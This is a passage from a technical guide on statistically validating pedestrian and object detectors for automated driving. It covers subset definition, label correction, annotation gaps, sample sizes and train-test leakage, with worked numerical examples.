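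The team ranks the remaining combinations by risk to help decide which should have their own limit. For each one, they estimate how often it occurs, how severe a failure would be, and how likely the detector is to fail. Sahu and Carlan (2024) explain in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* why coverage alone is a poor guide. Using a coverage metric to choose new test data can lead to candidates such as "sunny with snow and a rainbow", so engineers have to filter them by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to record.

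A team can screen for faults in the subsets defined by each attribute and each pair of attributes, then set formal limits for the few dozen subsets that rank highest. The ranking depends on guesses about where the detector will fail, so an unsuspected weakness may rank low unless the team also searches for weak subsets automatically.

### A full grid for one stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) instead tested every combination of the conditions they varied. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of occlusion, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. They work or worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

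The test used five detectors, all trained on a general-purpose image dataset, to detect the sign. A scenario passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. Many scenarios passed. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun reduced confidence the most, but occlusion alone could cause a failure. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres.

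The grid has one scenario per combination, which is too few to estimate an error rate for any one combination, so Vassilev and colleagues pooled the results. Each curve for a level of fog and occlusion combines 81 scenarios, and each cell in their charts of two weather conditions combines 108. A random sample of the grid could have estimated these averages with fewer runs, and they suggest random sampling for future work. They acknowledge that testing every combination kept them from adding more factors or using finer levels.

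Some combinations are also implausible. The grid contains 216 scenarios with rain but no cloud, which a constraint like the one for wet roads would have removed.

The rainy scenarios have a more serious problem, because the test used the dry stopping distance for them too. By the paper's formula, the car needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt. If the detectors recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain, they would pass the test, but the car would stop about 20 metres past the sign. A team that defines a subset by weather has to check whether the weather also changes the required recognition distance.

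### What every subset result assumes

The miss rate of a subset is still an average. A team that applies it to everyone in the subset assumes that no other attribute would split the subset into parts with very different miss rates.

The idea resembles equivalence classes in software testing, where one test stands for a group of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with automated trains, derives such classes from an ontology and treats each class as one abstract test case. Testing one input per class is often reasonable for conventional software, because the program runs the same lines of code for every input in the class. This reasoning does not apply to neural networks, because two pedestrians with identical labels can differ in clothing, pose or background, and the detector may find only one of them.

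Take the 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians at night, of whom the detector misses 200. Suppose nobody has labelled their clothing:

| Clothing | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Dark | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The subset's 20% miss rate has the same problem as the overall figure. It describes neither group, and it holds only while one person in five wears dark clothes. If half the people wear them in winter, the miss rate rises to 35% with no change to the detector.

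Splitting the subset by clothing solves the problem, provided that each half is itself roughly homogeneous. But the dark-clothing subset has only 200 pedestrians, so the estimate of its miss rate is less certain. To get 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothing, the team has to record 5,000 partly hidden people at night. If partly hidden people at night make up 1% of the pedestrians the team meets in ordinary driving, it has to encounter 500,000 pedestrians or deliberately seek out those who fit the subset.

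A team can't keep splitting subsets forever, and it can never prove that a subset is homogeneous. But it can break down each subset's result by every other label it has and see whether the miss rates differ. In the example, this works only if someone has labelled the clothing.

### Why "far" begins at 50 metres

Distance has no natural categories like day and night, so the team has to choose where to divide it. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives a boundary from the driving task. The car drives at up to 60 km/h in a city and must stop comfortably if somebody is crossing. This takes around 50 metres, by the paper's estimate, so the detector has to identify pedestrians reliably by the time they are that close. It can be less certain about pedestrians farther away. The published safety case for SMIRK,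 a pedestrian-braking system, also separates near from far pedestrians.

The reasoning is sound, but the figure depends on its assumptions. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. At that constant rate, it would stop in three seconds, over 25 metres. The other 25 metres could allow for a second and a half of travel before the brakes act, or for braking half as hard. The stop-sign study's formula, with a one-second reaction time, gives 36 metres on dry asphalt at this speed and 74 on wet. A team could defend any of these figures, so it should choose one before it sees the results.

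Suppose the limit for near pedestrians is a miss rate of 2%, and the test gives these results:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |
| 30–45 m | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 45–50 m | 500 | 55 | 11% |

If the "near" subset ends at 50 metres, the detector misses 110 of 5,000 pedestrians, or 2.2%, and fails. If someone then argues that "near" should end at 45 metres, the detector misses 55 of 4,500, or 1.2%, and passes. The 500 pedestrians between 45 and 50 metres, who are harder to detect, have moved into the "far" subset, which probably has a looser limit.

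The team can guard against this by writing down each boundary and the reason for it before testing. Afterwards, it can report whether moving the boundary slightly would change the verdict. Here it would, because the detector is weakest between 45 and 50 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake. Even a pass at 50 metres would not have shown that the detector works at that distance, so the team needs a separate result for a narrow band around it.

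Subset boundaries should also match the limits of the ODD. One British trial vehicle described by BSI was allowed to operate in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, while the suggested band for heavy rain runs from 7.6 to 50 mm an hour. A "heavy rain" subset could therefore consist mostly of data from rain in which this vehicle was not allowed to operate.

### Subsets for learned planners

The subsets so far have been groups of objects or images. Some vehicles also use a learned planner, which chooses a path based on the detected objects. An end-to-end driving model goes from sensor data to a path or steering commands in one step, and may not output bounding boxes for pedestrians at all. For both kinds of model, a subset is a class of scenarios, and an error is a driving outcome such as a collision, a missed stop or needless hard braking.

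In ISO's terms, an ODD describes operating conditions, such as wet motorways, and a scenario adds events, such as a car cutting in from the right and then braking. The useful attributes for scenarios are therefore gaps, speeds and the behaviour of other road users. Weather may matter less to a planner that receives a finished list of objects. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) describes one ontology that leaves out environmental conditions because its developers wanted to test only the decision component. An end-to-end model needs both environmental and behavioural attributes. Adding four behavioural attributes to the earlier six, again with four values each, increases the number of combinations from 4,096 to more than a million.

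Limits are simpler when they apply to outcomes. The calculation by Werling and colleagues already gives a limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour in a scenario. A team can compare this directly with the share of test drives that go wrong, without converting misses per image into failed encounters. The wet-road problem in the stop-sign study also disappears if the simulation models tyre grip correctly, because the test records whether the car stops at the sign. However, a whole drive yields only one result.

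The drives also have to let the model's decisions take effect. If engineers only replay a recording and compare the model's path with the human driver's, the other cars can't react to the model, and a path that differs from the human's may be just as safe. In a simulation, other road users can react, but the results depend on how realistically they behave.

The homogeneity assumption is harder to satisfy too. A car that cuts in 30 metres ahead may pose no problem, while one that cuts in at 8 metres leaves almost no time to brake, so a single "cut-in" subset can mix trivial drives with nearly impossible ones. Splitting it by the gap helps, but the gap depends partly on the model being tested. An aggressive model will create short gaps far more often than a cautious one that hangs back. If the team sorts drives by the gap that occurred, it compares the two models on different situations. It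 should instead define the subsets by the starting positions and by what the other car does, so that both models face the same test.

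## Labelling the data by subset and correcting for wrong labels

Once a team has chosen its attributes, it has to find their values for every pedestrian in the test set. Annotators' bounding boxes show where people are, but usually not whether it was foggy or what anyone was wearing. Teams get this information from recording logs, human annotators, simulators, or models that label images automatically. A wrong label puts a pedestrian in the wrong subset, and enough wrong labels can make poor performance on a subset look acceptable.

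### Logs and human annotators

The easiest labels to produce come from the recording itself. A test vehicle logs the time and its position, from which software can calculate the sun's height and look up the type of road on a map. These labels describe the car's situation rather than what the camera records, so a drive through a tunnel at noon is still labelled as daylight. In *M4World* (2026), which describes a model that generates driving video, the logs supplied sensor settings, vehicle positions and maps, but an AI model had to label the weather and time of day. The labelling model used only the first frame of each clip, so if rain starts halfway through, the label is wrong for the rest.

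Human annotators can label what is in the image. *BDD100K* (2018) introduced a public driving dataset of the same name, which labels each image with one of six weather conditions, one of six scene types and one of three times of day, and flags each object that is partly hidden. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out that the weather labels have no levels of severity. A team whose ODD allows only light rain therefore can't use them to separate light rain from heavy rain.

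People's attributes are harder to label. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) added skin tone labels to BDD100K and found that even the same annotator labelled the same person inconsistently. The study then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 487 in the validation images. A box that size might be 160 pixels high in an image 720 pixels high, so these people were fairly close to the car. For the training images, three crowd workers labelled each person, and the study used only the labels on which they agreed, as *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes. Both filters produce cleaner labels but remove the people who are hardest to see, whom a detector is also most likely to miss.

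Simple agreement between annotators can be misleading because some of it occurs by chance. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) labelled gender and age by hand in four datasets and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance. For example, if two annotators each label 90% of people as adults, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

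The main drawback is cost. Three opinions on six attributes for 100,000 pedestrians would take 1.8 million judgements.

### Simulators

In a simulator, the program that draws the scene already has every attribute stored. The Lamarr Institute describes how researchers modified the source code of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to export these attributes along with the images. The labels are exact, and once the software works, producing more takes only computing time. Engineers can also move one pedestrian around a scene while keeping everything else the same. However, a miss rate measured on simulated pedestrians may not hold for real ones.

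### Vision-language models

A vision-language model processes images together with text, so it can label attributes without special training for each one. An early example, CLIP, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. To label age, a program measures how closely a picture matches "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", then picks the closer match.

Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, tested CLIP on cropped pictures of pedestrians. On 60 people from Cityscapes, it was right about gender 92% of the time but about trouser colour only 48% of the time, apparently because it responded to the dominant colour in the picture. Even these figures are favourable, because each person covered at least 25,000 pixels and the human judges only had to find CLIP's answer plausible.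 On simulated pedestrians, whose true attributes were known, CLIP was right about gender 71% of the time and trouser colour 17% of the time.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested larger models on 232 elements of an ODD, such as road markings and types of weather, with ten images of each. Given a plain list of labels, GPT-4o recognised the right element in 40% of images. Splitting the task among five specialised prompts with definitions and step-by-step instructions raised this to 73%. With the plain list, asking the model to re-examine its answers lowered accuracy from 40% to 36%. The best method used about 24,000 tokens of text per image, or 2.4 billion for 100,000 images, and submitted each image five times. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for use on board a vehicle but useful offline with human oversight. Their models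 date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. However, most of the images showed daytime scenes, and the test could not count false labels because each image had only one correct answer.

Results at night can be much worse. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, asked three small open models to label the weather in images from northern Europe. The best of the three on fog, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right in these shares of images, with 100 images per cell:

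| True weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

A team that relied on this model would put nearly all of its images of light fog at night in the wrong subsets. Some of the errors may come from unclear definitions. The model labelled 53 of the 200 clear images as snow, and it also labelled 47 of those as having snow on the road, so it may have applied the label "snow" to snow on the ground.

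### From CLIP labels to weak subsets

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) proposes a method that uses CLIP to label the data and tries to correct for errors in the labels. It starts with a list of attributes from the ODD, such as age, clothing colour and whether the person looks blurred. A program crops each pedestrian from the test images, discards the small ones, and uses CLIP to assign a value for each attribute. The program also compares the output of the model under test with the annotations and records an error as 1 and a success as 0. This produces a table with one row per pedestrian.

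A search algorithm called SliceLine then ranks the subsets defined by one or two attributes, based on their error rates and sizes. A person checks 60 pictures for each value of each attribute to find out how reliable the labels are. The program uses the results to correct the error rates and runs the search again. It then merges the two rankings and discards subsets whose labels are too poor to correct.

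### Correcting the error rate

Take an invented set of 9,000 pedestrians, whom a model has labelled by clothing:

| Assigned label | True clothing | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Dark | Light | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Light | Dark | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Light | Light | 7,600 | 380 | 5% |

The detector misses 30% of people in dark clothes, but the team sees only the assigned labels. The detector misses 200 of the 1,000 people labelled "dark", or 20%, so it appears to pass if the limit for this subset is 25%.

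Let *C* mean that a pedestrian has the label "dark" and *S* that the clothing really is dark. Two numbers describe the labels. The first, *p* = P(S|C), is the share of people labelled "dark" who are in dark clothes, here 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. The second, *q* = P(not S|not C), is the share of people labelled "light" who are in light clothes, here 7,600 / 8,000 = 0.95. The observed error rates mix the two true ones:

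P(e|C) = *p* × P(e|S) + (1 − *p*) × P(e|not S)

P(e|not C) = (1 − *q*) × P(e|S) + *q* × P(e|not S)

These equations assume that the labelling errors are independent of the detector's errors, so the detector misses 30% of people in dark clothes whether or not their label is right. To remove P(e|not S), multiply the first equation by *q* and the second by (1 − *p*), then subtract. The right-hand side becomes (*p* + *q* − 1) × P(e|S), which gives the correction:

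P(e|S) = [P(e|C) × *q* + P(e|not C) × (*p* − 1)] / (*p* + *q* − 1)

In the example, P(e|not C) is 500 / 8,000, or 6.25%. The true miss rate is therefore (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.0625 × 0.4) / 0.55 = 0.165 / 0.55 = 30%, and the detector fails.

The corrected miss rate is only as accurate as the estimates of *p* and *q*. If *p* is estimated by checking 60 pictures, its true value could plausibly be between 0.48 and 0.72, which puts the corrected miss rate between 37% and 26%.

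### When labelling and detection fail together

The labeller's and detector's errors are often not independent, because the same conditions cause both. For example, a person who is far away or in deep shadow appears as only a few dark pixels. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the people in dark clothes who are labelled correctly, but 45% of those labelled incorrectly. The true miss rate is still 30%, since (120 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.30. But the observed rates are now 14% for people labelled "dark" and 7% for the rest. The formula raises the estimate from 14% to 19%, so the detector still appears to meet the 25% limit.

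The full formula by Gannamaneni and colleagues has two further terms for this dependence. The first, for people in the subset, is the difference between the miss rates of those with wrong and right labels, here 25 percentage points, multiplied by *pq* / (*p* + *q* − 1) − *r*, where *r* is the share of people in dark clothes whom the model labels correctly. In the example, the multiplier is 0.57 / 0.55 − 0.6 = 0.44, so the term adds 11 points, which gives the true 30%.

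The second term concerns people outside the subset and corrects in the opposite direction. If people in light clothes whom the model labels "dark" are harder to detect than other people in light clothes, the simple formula overstates the subset's miss rate. With the same *p* and *q*, a ten-point difference in miss rate between these two groups would require subtracting about seven points from the formula's result.

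To calculate these terms, the team has to label a large enough sample by hand to measure the detector's error rates for people with right and wrong labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider this too much work, especially for combinations of attributes, and use only the simple formula. However, the multipliers depend only on label quality, so a team can work out how strong the dependence would have to be to change a verdict.

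### Tests with known answers

To test the method, Gannamaneni and colleagues generated a table of 200,000 rows with nine two-valued attributes, then added labelling errors at three levels and ran each level 100 times. With good labels, where *p* was above 80%, the search found the same weak subsets with and without correction. With medium labels (40% to 70%) and bad ones (10% to 40%), the uncorrected error rates differed too little between attribute values, so the search missed many weak subsets. The corrected rates were close to the true ones or too high, and the merged ranking recovered far more weak subsets but also produced some false alarms. The test deliberately left out correlations, so it does not show how well the method works when labelling and detection fail together.

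A second test used CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs with human labels for 40 attributes. The model under test had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and was right 94% of the time. The seven highest-ranked weak subsets all involved hats. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% by CLIP's labels, 61% after correction, and 69% by the human labels. Across the seven subsets, the uncorrected rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too low. Six of the corrected rates were 4 to 18 points too high, and the other was 8 points too low. This suggests that the correction is accurate enough to find weak subsets but not to check whether their error rates are within a limit.

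They also compared three methods that group similar images without a list of attributes. The top-ranked group from each method overlapped by at most 32% with any of the five weakest subsets according to the human labels. The comparison favours their own method, because the other three can find weaknesses in attributes not on the list.

### When the labels are too poor to correct

The denominator, *p* + *q* − 1, measures how informative the labels are. If it is zero, people in dark clothes are as common among those labelled "light" as among those labelled "dark", so no formula can recover the true error rate. If it is close to zero, the formula magnifies small errors in its inputs.

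For example, in the 2023 study by Gannamaneni and colleagues, CLIP's labels for pale skin in CelebA matched the human labels for only 7% of the people it labelled as pale, but for 98% of those it labelled as not pale. The denominator in the correction is therefore 0.07 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.05. In the 2025 tests, the uncorrected search ranked pale people in hats as the weakest subset, and the quality check discarded that subset.

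Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to three existing models, two for road scenes and one for railways. The table shows the weakest subset for each model, with the denominator calculated from their published label checks. For two attributes, their method multiplies the two denominators.

| Model and dataset | Average error | Weakest subset | Pedestrians | Corrected error | Denominator |
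|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurred, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% | 0.19 |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% | 0.28 |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% | 0.18 |

These results are worth following up, but they are weak evidence. All five of the weakest BDD100K subsets include "not blurred", which would mean the detector does worse on sharp pictures of people than on blurred ones. But CLIP's "not blurred" label was right only 48% of the time, and with 60 checks per value, the true denominator could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.36.

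On Cityscapes, all five weakest subsets include dark skin, which would be a serious finding, but the human check confirmed only 55% of CLIP's dark-skin labels. Many scenes in the dataset are grey, and CLIP may have given this label to people in shade, who are harder to detect whatever their skin tone. If so, the correction overstates the problem.

The railway figure of 100% appears to be capped, because the paper reports an error 46 percentage points above the average of 64.4%, which would be 110%.

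### What a team can show without independence

*Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error from wrong labels, even without independence. The bound applies to the gap in a model's results between two groups of people when a classifier supplies another attribute, such as the topic of a comment. If the classifier's precision and recall are at least 1 − γ in both groups, the measured gap is wrong by at most 2γ.

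By the same reasoning, the measured error rate for a single subset is within γ of the true rate. In the clothing example, precision and recall are both 60%, so a measured miss rate of 20% means only that the true rate is between 0% and 60%. If both were 98%, the measured rate would be within two percentage points of the true one.

For subsets with a formal limit, a team therefore needs labels that people have checked. The team has to check the 1,000 pedestrians labelled "dark" and also look for people in dark clothes among the 8,000 labelled "light". Checking only the "dark" group would remove the 400 who don't belong, but it would leave out the 400 people in dark clothes whom the model labelled "light". In the example where labelling and detection fail together, the 600 who remain have a miss rate of 20%, and the detector wrongly passes.

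### People whom nobody annotated

Even with perfect subset labels, the miss rate is wrong if annotators failed to draw boxes around some pedestrians. The scoring program counts a false detection when the detector finds one of these pedestrians, and does not count a miss when the detector overlooks one.

Suppose annotators drew boxes around 1,000 partly hidden people at night, and the detector missed 200 of them. The annotators overlooked another 150, of whom the detector found 30 and missed 120. The measured miss rate is 20%, but the true one is 320 / 1,150, or 28%. The program also counts the 30 correct detections of unlabelled people as false.

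In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four well-known datasets, with at least 11 opinions on the class of each object. The number of objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and by 60% in KITTI. The added objects were mainly small, partly hidden or densely packed. The KITTI figure is inflated because it includes objects in areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". When only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear were counted, the missing objects amounted to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. These shares cover all types of object, and the share for partly hidden pedestrians could be much higher.

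Conditions such as darkness probably make annotation worse too. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) used only daytime images in clear weather from BDD100K to get the best possible labels.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is, and the new annotations changed scores in both directions. On Cityscapes, all six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested scored higher. On KITTI, average precision fell from 74.7% to 26.7% for YOLOv8-L, which had been trained on that dataset, and rose from 29.2% to 39.4% for Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector. Grounding DINO therefore overtook YOLOv8-L, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable. They suggest that the models trained on KITTI had adapted to its original annotations.

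Rechecking every image is expensive, so they also tested ways to find likely annotation errors automatically. The most effective was to review detections that match no annotation, starting with the most confident. On Cityscapes, this found 44% of the errors, and 28% of the cases it flagged were real errors. This method can't find people whom both the annotators and the detector missed, such as the 120 in the example. To find them, a team needs other evidence, such as LiDAR data or a later frame in which the car is closer and the person is easier to see.

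## How much independent data each subset needs

Once people have checked the labels, the team can count the pedestrians in each subset. Whether there are enough depends on the limit, how sure the team wants to be, and how many of those pedestrians provide independent evidence.

### Why a 1% limit takes 299 pedestrians

Suppose the detector finds all of 100 partly hidden pedestrians. A detector that misses 1% of such pedestrians would also find all 100 about 37% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the detector's miss rate is below 1%.

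To work out how many would be enough, let α be the limit and treat each of *n* pedestrians as an independent draw. A detector whose true miss rate equals α finds one pedestrian with probability 1 − α, and all *n* with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A worse detector has an even smaller chance. The team wants this chance to be at most δ, the risk it accepts of passing a detector that exceeds the limit:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore *n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

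With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 pedestrians with no misses. This is the zero-failure bound, and its confidence level is 1 − δ, here 95%. The confidence level is how often the procedure avoids passing a bad detector, not the probability that this particular detector is good enough.

For small limits, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/α. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, after *n* pedestrians and no misses, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, so the 200 people in dark clothing from the earlier example could support a limit of 1.5% at best.

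A detector that misses a pedestrian can still pass if the test includes more pedestrians. The Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) method sets the upper bound at the error rate for which the probability of the observed number of misses or fewer is δ. To keep this bound at or below 1%, the team needs 473 pedestrians if the detector misses one and 628 if it misses two.

A limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as much data. At 95% confidence, a 0.1% limit takes 2,995 pedestrians without a miss, and a 0.01% limit takes almost 30,000. Raising the confidence to 99% adds much less, increasing the number needed for the 1% limit from 299 pedestrians to 459.

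Every subset has to reach its own number. In the earlier allocation, the team split a budget of one collision per million kilometres among three subsets. The table shows how far the vehicle would have to drive, without a single failure, to support each limit at 95% confidence:

| Subset | Limit on failed encounters | Encounters needed | Ordinary driving needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.056% | 5,391 | 6 million km |
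| Night, in full view | 0.33% | 898 | 10 million km |
| Night, partly hidden | 2% | 149 | 15 million km |
| All encounters together | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 million km |

Partly hidden pedestrians have the loosest limit and need the fewest encounters, but they take the longest to record because the vehicle meets only ten of them in a million kilometres. In ordinary driving, the distance needed for a subset, in millions of kilometres, is about three divided by its share of the collision budget, so splitting the budget among more subsets increases the distance.

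### What a good detector needs to pass

A team that records exactly 299 pedestrians will probably be disappointed. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the detector gets through all 299 without a miss only 22% of the time. The probability that a test succeeds when the detector really is within the limit is called the power of the test. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, it rises with the number of pedestrians as follows:

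| Pedestrians | Misses allowed | Power if the true rate is 0.5% | Power if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate how many samples a team needs to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.05%, the team needs 19,439 samples for an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, over six times the minimum if no failures occur. For the same chance at 99% confidence, it needs 31,839.

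The number of pedestrians needed grows quickly as the true miss rate approaches the limit. With a true rate of 0.9% and a limit of 1%, a test needs about 60,000 pedestrians to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit. Improving the detector may then be cheaper than recording more data. A team can plan the test size by estimating the miss rate from development data.

Showing that a detector exceeds its miss-rate limit can take far less data than showing that it meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and the detector actually misses 20% of partly hidden people. Missing at least three of 20 independent, partly hidden pedestrians is enough to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is above the limit, and this detector has about a 79% chance of missing that many.

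The team also has to set the test size beforehand. Suppose it records 299 pedestrians, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 473 pedestrians, hoping for no more misses. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, so the risk of passing it rises from 5% to about 7.5%. Some statistical tests allow for interim looks at the data, but the simple bounds above do not.

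### Why 10,000 frames can be worth 490

The bounds above assume independent draws, but as earlier examples showed, a detector that misses an object in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. They use the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size, it is about

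1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of frames in each sequence and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between sequences. If ρ is 0, frames from one sequence are as varied as frames from different ones. If ρ is 1, the detector is either right in every frame of a sequence or wrong in every frame.

For 10,000 frames in 250 sequences of 40 frames each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. The data are therefore equivalent to 10,000 / 20.5, or about 490, independent frames. If the detector made no errors, treating all 10,000 frames as independent would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate, while using 490 gives 0.6%.

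Labelling more frames from the same sequences adds little independent data. If the team labels 80 frames per sequence instead of 40, it labels 20,000 frames in total but has the equivalent of only 494 independent frames. If it spreads the original 10,000 labels over 500 sequences of 20 frames each, it has the equivalent of about 950.

The effective number is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers groups of similar test prompts for language models, calls using it in a binomial bound a first-order heuristic. The paper describes a beta-binomial model as preferable, in which each group has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution.

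For a 1% limit with ρ = 0.5 and no misses, the design effect gives a requirement of 154 sequences of 40 frames, while a beta-binomial model gives only 70. The beta-binomial result depends on an assumption about how miss rates vary between sequences, and a test without misses can't be used to check that assumption or to estimate ρ. Counting each sequence as one unit takes 299 sequences but requires no value for ρ.

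The right unit also depends on the claim. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue that the unit has to match whatever will be new when the model is in use. If a model will analyze the brain waves of new patients, 600 recorded segments from 30 people count as 30 units. A pedestrian detector has to detect new people on new drives, so each recorded encounter counts as at most one unit. Even separate encounters may be too similar to count separately if the team filmed them all on the same street on one rainy evening.

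### Testing on streets from the training data

Near-identical frames also cause leakage when they appear in both the training and the test data. The detector then does well on scenes it memorized in training, so the measured miss rate is too low, no matter how large the test set is.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect on a Volvo dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences. They trained a detector on five sequences and tested it on the other two. Then they copied some of the test images into the training data, trained the detector again and repeated the test:

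| Test images copied into training | Mean average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.563 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| All | 0.835 | 0.800 |

Copying 10% of the images improved results on the other 90% as well. If recall had risen to 0.80 on the copied images alone, overall recall would have reached only about 0.50. The other images probably improved because a random tenth of a sequence includes a close neighbour of almost every remaining frame.

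When Babu and colleagues split KITTI by image number, they found 851 pairs of training and test images with the same perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays the same under small changes to a picture. They concluded that a simple split of this popular dataset leaks data between the training and test sets. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), some engineers said they had never noticed leakage in their work, while two blamed it on similar images from the same scene. Another blamed constantly re-splitting the data, which leaves no valid test set.

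Rare subsets are especially prone to leakage between training and test data. If all the rain in a dataset comes from three drives, a random split by frame puts frames from all three in both the training and test sets. Assigning whole drives to either training or testing is safer, but it leaves at most two rainy drives for testing if any are used for training.

Separating drives may not be enough to make subsets independent if the drives pass the same places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end driving, lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original data and once on data from separate areas, then compared the two versions on scenes that neither had seen. The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale when the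 places were new to them. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

The loss was concentrated where one of the original training drives had passed. Elsewhere, the models trained on the original data were no better. Poh and colleagues acknowledge a conflicting study in which removing Pittsburgh from one model's training data did not reduce performance, but that study used partly re-rendered scenes. The effect also appears in object detection on nuScenes, where mean average precision fell from 0.418 to 0.328 when the training and test areas were separate, although that comparison also changed the test scenes.

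One remedy is to divide the map into regions, as *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) does, cutting a recording in two where it crosses a border. Cityscapes goes further and assigns each city to a single part of the dataset, as Abrecht and colleagues note. How much geographic separation a team needs depends on its ODD. A taxi service confined to one district will drive on the streets in its training data, so it can test on those streets with recordings from new days, while a car sold across a continent needs test data from places outside its training data.

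### A LiDAR detector counted by frame and by recording

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much a verdict can depend on the unit. They studied whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. The detector consists of four separately trained networks and reports a car in LiDAR data only if at least three of them agree.

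Software then discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung tried two measures of uncertainty. One rises as the networks disagree more about the position and size of the box, and the other as they become less confident that a car is there. To meet the target, the share of wrong detections among those that remain in a frame, averaged over frames, must not exceed a limit. The target does not cover missed cars.

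They chose each threshold on data from one condition, by a method that guarantees the limit there with 95% confidence if the units are independent. Then they applied it unchanged to another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. There are three outcomes:

- **Applicable:** the whole interval is at or below the limit, so the data show that the target holds in the new condition.
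- **Not applicable:** the whole interval is above the limit, so the data show that the target fails there.
- **Not determined:** the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, so the data show neither.

Some transfers could not be tested because even the strictest threshold failed in the condition where it had to be chosen.

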